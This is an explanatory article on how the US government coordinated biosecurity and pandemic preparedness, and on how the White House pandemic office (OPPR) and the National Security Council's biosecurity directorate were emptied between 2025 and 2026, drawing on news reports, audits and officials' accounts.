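# The Trump administration's cuts to federal biosecurity teams, January 2025 to August 2026

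## How the federal government organized biosecurity before 2025

During 2025 the second Trump administration emptied, merged or broke up several of the US government offices that planned for pandemics and biological attacks. By August 2026 the White House was working to strengthen biological safeguards again, as officials increasingly feared that artificial intelligence could make deadly pathogens easier to create, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The affected White House offices were small and ran no laboratories, hospitals or vaccine stockpiles. They coordinated other parts of the government, so what the cuts removed depends on how the United States had divided the work.

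### Biosecurity and biodefense

Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents, for example with locks and staff checks at a laboratory that stores anthrax. The related term biosafety is about accidents. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2018) defined biodefense more broadly, as everything done to counter biological threats, prepare for them, and respond and recover afterwards, whether the cause is a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists biosecurity as one part of biodefense, alongside disease surveillance, arms control and the development of vaccines and drugs.

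In practice, many officials use "biosecurity" to include pandemic preparedness, so a count of the White House's biosecurity staff may well include people who worked mainly on bird flu or Ebola. The two problems overlap. The doctors and laboratories that would first notice an attack are mostly the same ones that notice a natural outbreak. The White House also noted in 2018 that an epidemic generates thousands of clinical samples, and careless handling of them could help someone develop a weapon.

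### Why no single agency is responsible

No single federal agency has ever been in charge of all biosecurity. ASPR lists 18 departments and agencies in its account of the national strategy, from the Department of Agriculture to the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. Within HHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and the National Institutes of Health funds much of the research on pathogens. The Department of Agriculture looks after livestock and crops. The intelligence agencies monitor foreign weapons programs, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guards the borders, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation handles the criminal case if someone deliberately releases a biological agent. The State Department handles diplomacy, including the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which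 audits the government for Congress, identified five key biodefense agencies in *Biodefense* (2017): DHS, HHS, the Department of Defense, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency.

Few of these programs began as biodefense. The epidemiologists who would trace an anthrax attack mostly work on ordinary disease, which keeps them in practice, and moving them to a separate biodefense department would take them away from that work. Auditors have therefore tended to accept the division and ask for better leadership over it. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) called the field inherently fragmented, and GAO had been asking since 2011 for a leader with enough time, authority and money to coordinate it. *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy*, which Bartels and Brookes wrote for the conservative Heritage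 Foundation during the COVID-19 pandemic, also described the enterprise as extremely fragmented and argued for better lines of authority over it.

### What coordination from the White House adds

In 2009 a new influenza virus carrying genes from pig, bird and human strains caused a pandemic. If a similar virus appeared in American pig herds and then in the people who tend them, three departments would have to respond, and none of their secretaries can give orders to the other two. The Department of Agriculture would decide whether to test the herds and stop farmers from moving animals. HHS would test the workers and order a vaccine, and DHS would decide what to do about travelers and livestock at the border. Health officials would want testing on farms as early as possible, while Agriculture would have to weigh the farmers' losses and the likelihood that other countries would stop buying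 American pork. Border officers could not sensibly change their screening until the other two departments had settled what the officers should look for.

When agencies disagree, "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge," a former official said in NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. These disputes usually go through the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for coordinating security policy across agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) describes a series of committees. Officials at the assistant secretary level meet first, with an NSC staff member as chair. What they cannot resolve goes to the departments' deputies, then to the department heads, and finally to the president. The lower committees are meant to work through disagreements before they reach the top, according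 to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard.

Federal agencies did not always coordinate on biodefense, even when the White House had a dedicated unit to coordinate them. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) found that agencies ran joint exercises for biological emergencies but did not routinely work together to follow up on the results.

### Three White House bodies

Three White House bodies shared the biological work by 2024, and a president has a different degree of freedom with each.

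Congress established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in December 2022 to advise the president on pandemics and coordinate federal agencies' preparations. Only Congress can abolish it. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* lets the director appoint "not more than 25" employees and borrow others if their agencies agree, but it sets no minimum, so the office can exist in law with nobody working there.

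The NSC also has a legal foundation, but a president can reorganize nearly everything inside it. Congress created the council in 1947, decides which cabinet members sit on it, and in 2016 capped its policy staff at 200. Beyond that, the Congressional Research Service found, lawmakers have little direct control over how the NSC is organized. Its staff works in units called directorates, each led by a senior director. A directorate lasts only as long as the president or the national security adviser wants it, and an executive order gives it little protection. President Joe Biden issued an order in 2021 that required a directorate for biological threats. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from the WHO*, which left the adviser to set up whatever directorates "he deems necessary and appropriate."

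The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, writes government-wide rules that other agencies apply to the research they fund. It has also written the federal policy on screening orders for made-to-order DNA. Gain-of-function research means experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. When Trump wanted new limits on it, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) assigned the drafting to OSTP's director, with help from the budget office and the national security adviser and advice from HHS. Drafting such rules still takes people who know the science and have time to negotiate with every agency concerned.

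### Detailees

Many of the people who do this work are detailees, officials whom a home agency lends to another office, usually while still paying their salaries. At the NSC, these loans typically last one to two years, according to *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council detailees as it reviews staffing* (Miller and Madhani, 2025), and the lending agencies include the State Department, the FBI and the CIA. The White House gets specialists who know their home agencies from the inside, without having to create permanent jobs.

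The same arrangement means a team can disappear without anyone being fired. Senior NSC staff tend to be political appointees, who leave with the president who chose them. Below them are detailees, who return to their home agencies at the same salary when their details end. A new national security adviser can end those details early or let them expire without requesting replacements. The detailees remain federal employees, but an epidemiologist back at the CDC can no longer call a meeting with the Departments of Agriculture and Homeland Security and expect them to attend.

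Staff detailed to the NSC from other agencies commonly stayed on from one administration to the next, even when the White House changed parties. Biden's outgoing national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the Trump team to keep them for at least the early months. In January 2025, his successor, Mike Waltz, instead told about 160 detailees from across the NSC to work from home during a staffing review, Miller and Madhani reported. Several in the counterterrorism directorate had learned the day before that they were going back to their agencies. An NSC spokesman said it was "entirely appropriate" to make sure the staff were committed to the president's agenda.

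### The unit that closed in 2018 and reopened in 2021

Presidents of both parties had rearranged the White House's biodefense staff before. George W. Bush's White House had a biodefense directorate, and a commentary in The Daily Signal later lamented that it disappeared when Barack Obama merged the homeland security and National Security Council (NSC) staffs. When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, the American response was slow and improvised until Obama put Ron Klain in charge of it. His administration concluded that the job needed a permanent office close to the president. In the fall of 2016, according to *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (Morrison, 2018), it created an NSC directorate for global health security and biological threats. Al Majalla reports that the outgoing team chose Beth Cameron, a career civil servant from the Pentagon, to lead the directorate to help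 it outlast the election.

The directorate lasted about sixteen months under Trump. In May 2018, just as Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak, its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left, and the national security adviser, John Bolton, broke up the team. A Washington Post report in the Press Herald said that two members went to the unit for weapons of mass destruction and that another's position moved to the unit for international organizations. Nobody replaced Ziemer. The administration said Bolton was making the whole NSC smaller and simpler, and a spokesman promised that work on health security and biodefense would continue "with the same resolve under the new structure."

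The fullest defense came two years later from Tim Morrison, who had run the merged unit. In *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*, Morrison (2020) wrote that the administration had combined three directorates whose subjects obviously overlapped: arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health. He thought the merged unit was stronger because its specialists worked side by side. He pointed out that the NSC staff had grown to nearly 400 people under Obama and that members of Obama's own administration thought it was too large. That part of his case is solid, because Congress had imposed its cap of 200 policy staff before Trump took office. The wish for a smaller NSC was therefore neither new nor aimed at health security.

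Critics doubted that streamlining fully explained the move. J. Stephen Morrison, a health policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (and not the Morrison who defended the unit), saw it as a sign that health security was not a real priority for the administration. He also thought Bolton was consolidating power, and he worried that no senior person would clearly be in charge of the next dangerous outbreak. Cameron, by then at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), had given the same warning in Government Executive (2018). According to NTI's summary of her view, she argued when COVID-19 arrived that closing the office had contributed to a "sluggish" American response.

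Cameron had run the old unit and Tim Morrison the new one, so neither is impartial. Their disagreement is partly about wording. J. Stephen Morrison acknowledged that Ziemer's team members were still in the White House, but it had lost a senior official whose only job was biosecurity. That was a serious loss if the White House's main contribution is to settle disagreements between departments. It is much harder to say whether the loss changed the course of the pandemic, because the early response had many other faults and there is no way to test how it would have gone with Ziemer's post filled.

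Four months after breaking up the team, the same administration issued the country's first National Biodefense Strategy, which Congress had ordered in 2016. The Washington Times (2018) reported that officials preparing the strategy found responsibilities spread across 15 agencies and that it was unclear who was in charge. The strategy brought natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks under one plan for the first time, with goals that ranged from spotting risks to recovering from an incident. An accompanying White House memorandum, *Support for National Biodefense*, made the secretary of HHS chair of a steering committee of eight agency heads, including those of Agriculture and Homeland Security. The national security adviser kept the lead on policy, and disputes the committee could not settle went to the NSC.

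GAO reviewed the arrangement in February 2020 and thought it was well designed. Officials at six of the eight agencies told the auditors that the process for finding gaps was good. They were much less sure what would happen when closing a gap required moving resources from one agency to another. GAO found no clear procedure for making or enforcing such decisions. The secretary of HHS chaired the committee, but he was only one of several cabinet members on it.

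In November 2019, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and experts called for restoring the old unit, and 27 senators wrote to the national security adviser about it in February 2020, as Jacobson (2021) recounted in *Biden restores White House office for global health security*. Biden restored it on his first day in office. His order, the White House's *Organizing and Mobilizing the United States Government* (2021), required a directorate on global health security and biodefense and moved responsibility for coordinating biodefense preparedness back to the national security adviser. Jacobson noted that Biden did not need the consent of Congress, and Bolton had not needed it in 2018 either.

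Biden's 2022 biodefense strategy kept most of the earlier strategy's content, and Congress added OPPR at the end of that year. Three former officials told the Post that as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) argued that a separate pandemic office had split pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense, and cautioned against treating every reorganization as a loss of preparedness. But it also raised concerns about how few people remained after the 2025 cuts.

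## The White House pandemic office

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) was the newest of the three White House bodies, and the only one that Congress had created specifically for biological threats. Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, and Richard Burr, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote the bill that created it, the PREVENT Pandemics Act (PREVENT stands for "Prepare for and Respond to Existing Viruses, Emerging New Threats"). Congress passed the bill in December 2022 as part of a much larger spending law. The Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* describes the act as the first broad set of legislative reforms to pandemic policy after COVID-19 began. Most of the act dealt with HHS and its agencies, but Congress put OPPR in the Executive Office of the President.

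### What Congress asked the office to do

The director of OPPR is the president's principal adviser on pandemics, and the president can appoint one without a Senate vote. The U.S. Code gives the director many duties, most of which involve coordinating other people's work. The director and the secretary of HHS co-chair the group of agencies that coordinates the development and purchase of medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs and tests needed in an emergency). The director also leads a working group on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness that includes HHS, Homeland Security, Defense and the White House budget office.

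The act requires the director to oversee joint exercises and the reports that agencies write afterwards, and to ensure that agencies act on the findings as far as is feasible. GAO found in 2023 that follow-up to joint exercises was weak.

The director must also appoint a liaison to industry within ten days of the start of a federal response to a dangerous outbreak. By the twentieth day of the response, the liaison must identify the affected industries and plan regular contact with them. Every two years the director must report to Congress on the main biological threats, who in the government is responsible for what, and the gaps in preparedness. A separate report, public as far as practicable, covers the next five years.

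The director's powers are much narrower than the duties. The act lets the director give departments "strategic direction" but not control their budgets or staff. Departments can also decline to share information with OPPR. An office like this has influence when departments believe the president supports it.

### Opening with borrowed staff

The office opened about half a year after Congress ordered it (KFF Health News, *White House Opens Permanent Pandemic Preparedness Office*, 2023). The White House (2023) announced the launch on July 21, 2023, and the first director, Paul Friedrichs, started on August 7. Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, had been medical adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and came from the NSC, where he was senior director for global health security and biodefense. The office took over the work of the White House's COVID-19 and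 mpox teams.

The NSC kept its own biological unit. Raj Panjabi, who had served as its senior director under Biden, said the unit dealt with threats abroad while OPPR concentrated on domestic ones (Goodman, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, CNN).

OPPR had almost no money of its own. Biden's fiscal 2024 budget did not request any for it because the act was so new. The White House instead transferred $250,000 from an account for unanticipated needs, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Congressional Budget Submission Fiscal Year 2025*. The money had to last two fiscal years and paid for one full-time position, so nearly all the other staff were on loan from other agencies.

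A Biden official told Time that the office cost about $2 million to run in 2024. That is eight times the transfer, so the official was probably including salaries that other agencies paid. Biden asked Congress for $6.2 million for fiscal 2025, enough for 27 full-time positions, with about nine-tenths of it for pay and benefits. Friedrichs later told Goodman that an office performing all its assigned functions would cost about $6.8 million. Congress did not set money aside for OPPR by name, and the office never operated on the scale of either of the larger figures.

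### Bird flu

The office's main test began in March 2024, when H5N1 bird flu was first detected in American dairy cattle. The response immediately involved the Department of Agriculture, the CDC, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to determine whether milk in stores was safe.

Friedrichs hosted calls with these three agencies, as well as the National Institutes of Health, ASPR and someone from the HHS secretary's office. The calls were daily at first, then three times a week, and weekly by the end of the Biden administration. Friedrichs told Goodman that the calls gave everyone "a shared set of facts" and an understanding of why the government had made each decision.

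David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, spent six months of 2024 at OPPR as a senior adviser. In Stanford's *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*, he described days full of meetings where the staff looked for common ground between agencies and set priorities. At the very least, he said, they tried to ensure that "there aren't disparate and contradictory actions." Relman himself was interested in what might come next, including how the virus could evolve. In May 2024, FDA commissioner Robert Califf told a Senate committee that OPPR was coordinating the response "at the highest level."

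Milk testing was one of the practical results. In April 2024 the Department of Agriculture required tests of lactating cows moving between states. Time reported that OPPR then worked with states to test more of the milk leaving dairies, since a batch can reveal infection among the cows that supplied it. The department announced a national milk-testing program in October. Twenty-eight states with nearly two-thirds of the country's dairy production had joined by January 2025, according to the White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Roadmap for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2025).

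The office also prepared in case the virus started spreading easily between people. It oversaw payments to drug companies for millions more doses of the existing type of H5N1 vaccine, and the White House expected to have 10 million doses by the end of March 2025, enough to give one dose to roughly 3 percent of the population. A pandemic would require far more, so OPPR worked with Moderna on an mRNA vaccine, which the company could adapt more quickly if the virus changed. The government had put $176 million into that work by January 2025. In February, Bloomberg News reported that the new administration was reconsidering a $590 million contract with Moderna, and Friedrichs told Goodman he was "very disappointed."

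Goodman, citing Friedrichs, wrote that OPPR spent $2.8 billion on compensating dairy farmers, testing milk and other measures. The White House gave nearly the same figure for everything the administration had dedicated to bird flu since 2022, a period that began before OPPR opened. The $2.8 billion is better read as money that other departments spent, some of it on programs that OPPR helped coordinate.

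The effect of the coordination is hard to judge. Relman worked for the office and Califf belonged to the same administration, so neither was independent. Outside experts were less impressed. In *Trump promises to change pandemic defenses created by Biden health officials*, Stobbe (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, described widespread frustration that the government was "under-reacting" to a serious threat. By then at least 66 people in the United States had caught the virus, most of them dairy or poultry workers with mild illness, and one person in Louisiana had died. More than nine months after the first infected herd, 22 states were still outside the milk testing program.

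### Medicines and drug supplies

OPPR also produced an inventory of all federal spending on medical countermeasures. HHS, the Pentagon and other agencies each fund research or buy products to stockpile, so two of them can fund similar products while nobody pays for a third that the country needs. One of the office's former leaders wrote in Think Global Health that the inventory showed what the country had and lacked, and helped shift research money toward emerging threats such as bird flu.

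According to the same article, OPPR established the Bio-5 Alliance, a partnership of the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea to protect supplies of important medicines. The National Security Council announced the group jointly with OPPR, according to the National Law Review. Officials and drug company executives first met in San Diego in June 2024, during a large biotechnology convention. UC San Diego hosted the meeting and described its subject as the causes of global drug shortages. The White House's *Readout of Inaugural Meeting of New Supply Chain Coalition* (2024) reported that participants discussed closer cooperation on policy, regulation and research, but it did not list any commitments.

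The White House said that OPPR had also helped manufacturers fix domestic supply problems with a new immunization, and that infant hospitalizations had fallen by more than 80 percent as a result. The immunization itself must account for most of that drop, but it could not protect infants whose doctors were unable to get it.

### The playbook

During 2024 OPPR's staff gathered lessons from earlier emergencies, across many agencies, into the Playbook for Biological Incident Response. It runs to nearly 300 pages and covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The White House outlined its three steps in January 2025:

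1. Within 24 hours of learning about a serious biological threat, the NSC calls the departments together to assess it.
2. If the threat to the United States is significant, the departments set up a joint structure to run the response within the next 24 to 48 hours. The playbook already names which agency leads and which ones support it.
3. The departments carry out the response, with leadership from the White House. Annexes give detailed instructions for situations that often come up.

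The second step is probably the most valuable, because arguments over who is in charge can take up the first days of an emergency. Biden's staff said they had practiced the procedure many times, including in their last weeks in office, and had sent the final version to every department.

The public has seen much less of it. On January 14, 2025, the White House released a 16-page document that Stobbe described as the public version of the playbook. The document mostly recounts what the Biden administration had done about COVID-19, bird flu and other diseases, and the three steps take up a few lines at the end.

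When OPPR was closing down in 2025, its staff passed the playbook to the NSC. A former official told NOTUS in 2026 that the Trump administration had probably "pulled it out," but did not know how closely anyone was following it. The playbook's first step depends on the NSC having people who can recognize a serious biological threat and convene the departments within a day.

### How the office emptied

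The office lost most of its staff in stages over about six months:

- **By January 20, 2025,** more than half of its 18 people were leaving. Friedrichs and his deputy, Nikki Romanik, were political appointees and made way for Trump's choices. Several of the 14 career staff were returning to their home agencies, Time reported.
- **After the inauguration,** six people remained for the new administration to inherit, according to the former leader's article in Think Global Health.
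- **In March,** Goodman reported that the office was about to be down to one person, and that it was unclear whom that person reported to. The White House had also removed OPPR's pages from its website.
- **By the end of June,** everyone had gone.

The January departures were mostly normal for a change of party in the presidency, but it was unusual that the White House did not replace the people who left. It also did not appoint a director in the first half of 2025, although Trump's January 20 order on the structure of the NSC listed the director of OPPR as a member, a seat Congress had already given the director. Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and biosecurity specialist, had a job at the NSC, but several news outlets reported in February that he had become OPPR's director. As late as 2026, NOTUS described him as the appointed head of OPPR.

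The published figures for the office's size at its height do not agree, and none of the sources explains how it counted:

| Source | Figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | 15 at the peak in 2024 | A narrower group, perhaps without political appointees or short-term advisers |
| Time | 18 in January 2025 | Everyone then in the office, including 14 career staff |
| Goodman | About 20 | A rounded figure for the whole team |
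| Think Global Health | More than 20 "experts" | Possibly everyone at the busiest point, including visiting advisers such as Relman |
| Executive Office of the President | 1 in fiscal 2023 and 2024 | Only full-time positions on OPPR's own payroll |

Time's figure of 18 is the safest to use because it has a date and a partial breakdown. The official figure of one is accurate as bookkeeping but would be a misleading measure of how many people did the work.

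After OPPR's staff left, agencies still held joint meetings on bird flu about twice a month, a source told Goodman, although it was not clear who attended. The calls had once been weekly but had already become less frequent under Biden, so the change was not dramatic. The shift in purpose was clearer, as a leading goal was now to lower the price of eggs. In late February, the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, announced a $1 billion plan against bird flu that promised affordable eggs. Preparing for a version of the virus that could spread between people had become less prominent. OPPR had assembled specialists in supply chains, vaccine development and public communication for that situation, but they had left.

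Friedrichs said he never had the chance to hand over OPPR's work to Parker. The playbook preserved the procedures, but a written plan cannot include everything the staff had learned about the people and agencies they dealt with.

### Trump's case for closing it

Asked in an interview with Time on April 27, 2024, whether he would disband the office, as he had disbanded the earlier NSC unit, Trump said he "probably would."

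One of his reasons was that nobody can know whether the next pandemic will come in 25 years or in 100, so the government could spend heavily preparing for something very distant. He also said that equipment bought in advance may be obsolete by the time it is needed, and that drugs that work against one virus may be useless against another. He preferred to move quickly once a threat appeared, and thought the country had learned how to do that during COVID-19. He called the office "a way of giving out pork" and "a very expensive solution to something that won't work." He added that closing it would not mean the government had stopped watching for outbreaks.

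Trump's point about stockpiles is reasonable, because masks and medicines expire and a government that prepares for the wrong virus wastes money. He could also cite Operation Warp Speed, his administration's program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, as proof that the country can mobilize fast. Many public health experts praised the program too, though several told Stobbe that it had built on decades of earlier research and planning.

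Earlier in the same interview, however, Trump complained that "the cupboards were bare" when COVID-19 arrived and that the country had no masks, gowns or ventilators. That was an exaggeration, since the national stockpile sent out nearly 72 million pieces of protective equipment early in the pandemic. But much of that equipment was about ten years old, and the government had not restocked after the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to the White House. If the shortages of 2020 were a serious failure, they are an argument for buying some supplies in advance and replacing them regularly.

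The larger problem is that most of Trump's reasons concern the cost of supplies, which OPPR did not buy. The office cost about $2 million a year. Even the fuller office that Biden wanted would have used only about 0.6 percent of the $1.01 billion he requested for the Executive Office of the President, mostly for salaries. Closing OPPR could save very little unless the government also cut the programs it coordinated. The wish to move quickly is, if anything, a reason to decide beforehand who will do what.

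### Why the president could empty the office but not abolish it

Only Congress can abolish OPPR, unlike the unit that John Bolton broke up in 2018. Time's interviewer made the two sound alike by describing OPPR in his question as something the Biden administration had created.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, saw the office as part of a wider pattern of Trump trying to undo what Congress had done. He told Goodman that when Congress has set up an agency, the president "can't dismantle it or transform it into another." Before the inauguration, though, Time had pointed out that Trump could get around this limit by denying the office resources and leaving its senior positions empty.

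The wording of the act makes that fairly easy. It sets no minimum number of staff. Under the act, a director "shall" head the office and the president appoints the director, but there is no deadline for filling a vacancy and no penalty for leaving one. The former leader writing in Think Global Health argued that the administration had a legal obligation to maintain the office. That is a fair reading of what Congress intended, but the act does not specify how anyone could enforce the obligation.

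The office's reporting duties are more definite. It must report to Congress every two years. Counting from the date of the act, the first report was due at the end of June 2024 and the second at the end of June 2026. By the second date the office had been empty for a year, and the White House did not put anyone in charge of it again until early July.

Murray accepted that Trump could not legally disband OPPR, but called it "deeply concerning that he has moved the statutorily created OPPR into the NSC." She told Goodman that Congress had made it a separate office for a reason, and that the country was facing outbreaks of measles and bird flu. She had met Friedrichs regularly to discuss the government's response, and said the office was supposed to answer to Congress.

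Panjabi, who had worked on pandemics under Biden, disagreed that separation was an advantage. He thought the NSC had a stronger policymaking process, which makes it easier to get things done, and better access to the computer systems that officials sometimes need for sensitive work. "Now that it's one person, in one office, I think that's good," he said. The Atlantic Council took a similar view in 2026. This is a good argument for merging two working teams, but a weaker defense of what happened in 2025, when most of OPPR's people left the White House instead of moving to the NSC.

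### Who can see the records

The move also made it harder for the public to learn what the government was doing. As a separate office, OPPR had to answer public requests for its records, such as notes of a meeting about bird flu. The Presidential Records Act protects the NSC's records from disclosure, Goodman reported. HHS had also stopped its regular news briefings on the bird flu outbreak after Trump took office.

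American Oversight (2026), a group that uses records requests to investigate the government, sent requests to OPPR and HHS in July 2026, soon after the White House named Sara Brenner to lead OPPR. It asked for their pandemic plans, the playbook, records of meetings OPPR had convened, and Brenner's messages about emerging diseases. The request to OPPR could not produce much about the previous twelve months, because nobody had been working there. The group may have had a better chance of getting the playbook from HHS, which had received its own copy before Biden left office.

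## The National Security Council's biosecurity staff

As OPPR lost its staff, the biosecurity directorate of the National Security Council (NSC) took over part of its work, but the directorate lasted only a few weeks longer than OPPR. The Biden administration had called it the directorate for global health security and biodefense, and the Trump administration renamed it biosecurity and pandemic response.

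### What the directorate did under Biden

The White House re-created the directorate by executive order in 2021 and made its senior director responsible for monitoring current and emerging biological threats. The senior director reported to the national security adviser and, on COVID-19, also to the president's COVID-19 coordinator. The job included overseeing the council of agencies that reviewed American work on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries detect and stop outbreaks. The order also gave the national security adviser 180 days to review the country's preparedness, from hospitals and medical supplies to the risks of new biotechnology.

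Beth Cameron, who had led the Obama-era unit, returned to lead this one and oversaw the American response to COVID-19 abroad, according to her Just Security profile. Raj Panjabi, who later held the post, told Goodman that the two offices worked closely together after OPPR took on domestic threats.

Many diseases concerned both offices. Stephanie Psaki, an NSC staff member and the first US coordinator for global health security, oversaw the response to mpox, Ebola and Marburg as global threats, according to Just Security's *Stephanie Psaki*. OPPR led the domestic response to mpox and Marburg, its former leader wrote in Think Global Health. In a Marburg outbreak, for example, the NSC would be responsible for American help to the affected country, while OPPR would want to know whether US hospitals could recognize an infected traveler.

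The offices' leadership also overlapped. In 2023 HSToday described Paul Friedrichs as both the NSC's senior director and the leader of the new OPPR.

### Gerald Parker's appointment

CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* reported in February 2025, citing two US officials, that Trump had chosen Parker to run the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). Parker, a veterinarian, had worked for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and had commanded the Army's research institute for infectious diseases. Under Biden he had led the advisory board drafting recommendations on research that could create riskier pathogens. At Texas A&M University he had worked on the links between animal and human health, useful experience while bird flu was spreading through dairy herds. Ashish Jha, Biden's former COVID-19 coordinator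 and a critic of many of Trump's appointments, called this one "a very good choice."

The report misstated Parker's job, which was senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the NSC. Goodman gave his correct title within weeks, but the White House never formally announced his appointment, and its press office did not answer her questions about his role, budget or staff. In July, Katherine Eban's STAT article *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* cited officials who said that he had never been the formal head of OPPR and that the White House had not corrected the earlier reports.

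The confusion is understandable because CBS News had reported that some of Trump's advisers wanted to fold OPPR into the NSC, and Parker took over some of OPPR's work and supervised one staff member as that office shrank.

The wrong title nevertheless kept circulating after STAT corrected it. In MedPage Today, Laub's *A White House Pandemic Office Is Being Sidelined. Here's Why That Matters* said that Parker had stepped down as head of OPPR, citing STAT. NOTUS made the same mistake in July 2026. The New Republic's *Trump's Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person*, which drew on the NOTUS article, then said that OPPR's head had resigned. A Bloomberg explainer published a month earlier, *Is the US Prepared for the Next Pandemic?* (Nix, 2026), correctly placed Parker at the NSC.

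OPPR had no director from Trump's inauguration until July 2026, so the mistake gives the false impression that Trump filled the post Congress had created and then lost the person in it. Although the post was empty, the order in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025) directed OPPR's director to replace Biden's 2024 global health security strategy "as soon as practicable."

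### Six months without enough staff

Parker inherited a small team from the Biden administration. Its members slowly departed, according to Think Global Health, but Cameron, Psaki and Jon Finer, who had all worked at Biden's NSC, wrote in an Atlantic essay excerpted in KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* (2025) that Parker's staff "had been pushed out." Both descriptions could be accurate if the White House ended some of the staff's loans from other agencies and let others run out.

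STAT reported that Parker spent months trying to rebuild the directorate, but the White House stymied him. He could not bring in more officials, and by the time he left he did not have an administrative assistant of his own. A person familiar with the situation compared him to someone "sitting next to the light tower when it's off." He resigned in July 2025 after roughly six months, leaving the directorate with one part-time employee. STAT's sources were anonymous, but Think Global Health and the Atlantic essay also described a unit that had stopped working.

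Even a senior director who knows a great deal about anthrax or bird flu can accomplish little without staff to circulate papers before each interdepartmental meeting and check afterwards whether the departments did what they agreed to do.

Parker may also have had trouble calling such meetings. In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026), a former acting senior director at the NSC, reported that the White House chief of staff suspended interagency meetings that the new senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East had tried to restart, and that the directors needed personal approval from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, to resume them. Curlee did not mention biosecurity, and Parker was attending meetings on bird flu, so it is unclear how far the restriction affected him.

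The White House rejected STAT's conclusion that it had lost expertise. A spokesperson said that the biosecurity portfolio had moved to the Homeland Security Council, which advises the president on domestic threats. But a single staff serves both councils under the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum that Trump issued on his first day back in office. Moving a subject between the councils puts it under a different adviser, in this case Miller, but does not add anyone to work on it. Officials told STAT that the directorate was not functioning, regardless of its place on the organizational chart.

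The move could still have helped, because a biosecurity official with Miller's support might have had more influence than one in the weakened NSC. Curlee described Miller's council as the more effective of the two, and White House sources said it ran "like clockwork." But Curlee listed its work as immigration, counterterrorism, cybersecurity and military deployments inside the United States, and no source describes a biosecurity team there in 2025.

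The spokesperson also said that thousands of administration employees worked on biosecurity risks (Wilkerson, 2025, *Tumult at FDA and the White House pandemic-preparedness office*). That is very likely true, given how many people at the CDC, the Pentagon and other agencies work on infectious disease. But the directorate was supposed to coordinate those people, and we cannot tell from their number who would settle a dispute between their departments.

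### How the whole NSC shrank

Parker's directorate was far from the only one to lose its people. The NSC went through several rounds of removals in 2025:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 22 | The White House sent about 160 detailees home. |
| April 2 | Trump dismissed several senior directors, including those for technology and the Middle East, after the activist Laura Loomer gave him a list of supposedly disloyal officials. |
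| May 1 | Mike Waltz and his deputy, Alex Wong, lost their posts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser. |
| May 23 | The White House removed dozens more staff and planned to merge or close some directorates. |
| July | The NSC's chief of staff and another senior official left in the same month as Parker. |

Curlee, whom the White House removed on April 2, described the first three rounds. Slattery and Holland (2025) reported the fourth for Reuters in *White House National Security Council slashes staff in dramatic restructuring, sources say*. TRT World's *White House said to be revamping National Security Council under Rubio's lead* (2025), citing the Associated Press and CNN, reported that more than 100 officials went on administrative leave in that round. Marine Link's *White House National Security Council has seen more departures than usual* (2025) reported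 that the other two officials left in July.

Totals for the NSC's staff are hard to compare. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the May reorganization would cut a staff of 350 by about half. Slattery and Holland put the NSC at more than 300 people under Biden, said it was already less than half that size before the May cuts, and expected about 50 to remain. Some of these figures probably include administrative and technical staff. Curlee counted only policy staff and found 186 at the end of Biden's term and fewer than 50 by June 2025, a drop of more than 70 percent. Curlee's count is the most useful here because the biosecurity directorate did policy work.

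Other directorates ended up much like Parker's. Curlee wrote that the Western Hemisphere directorate had a senior director but no working-level staff, and that nobody at the NSC worked on Africa, where several recent Ebola outbreaks had begun. Counterterrorism grew over the same period, so the White House was still willing to staff subjects it considered urgent, which did not include biosecurity.

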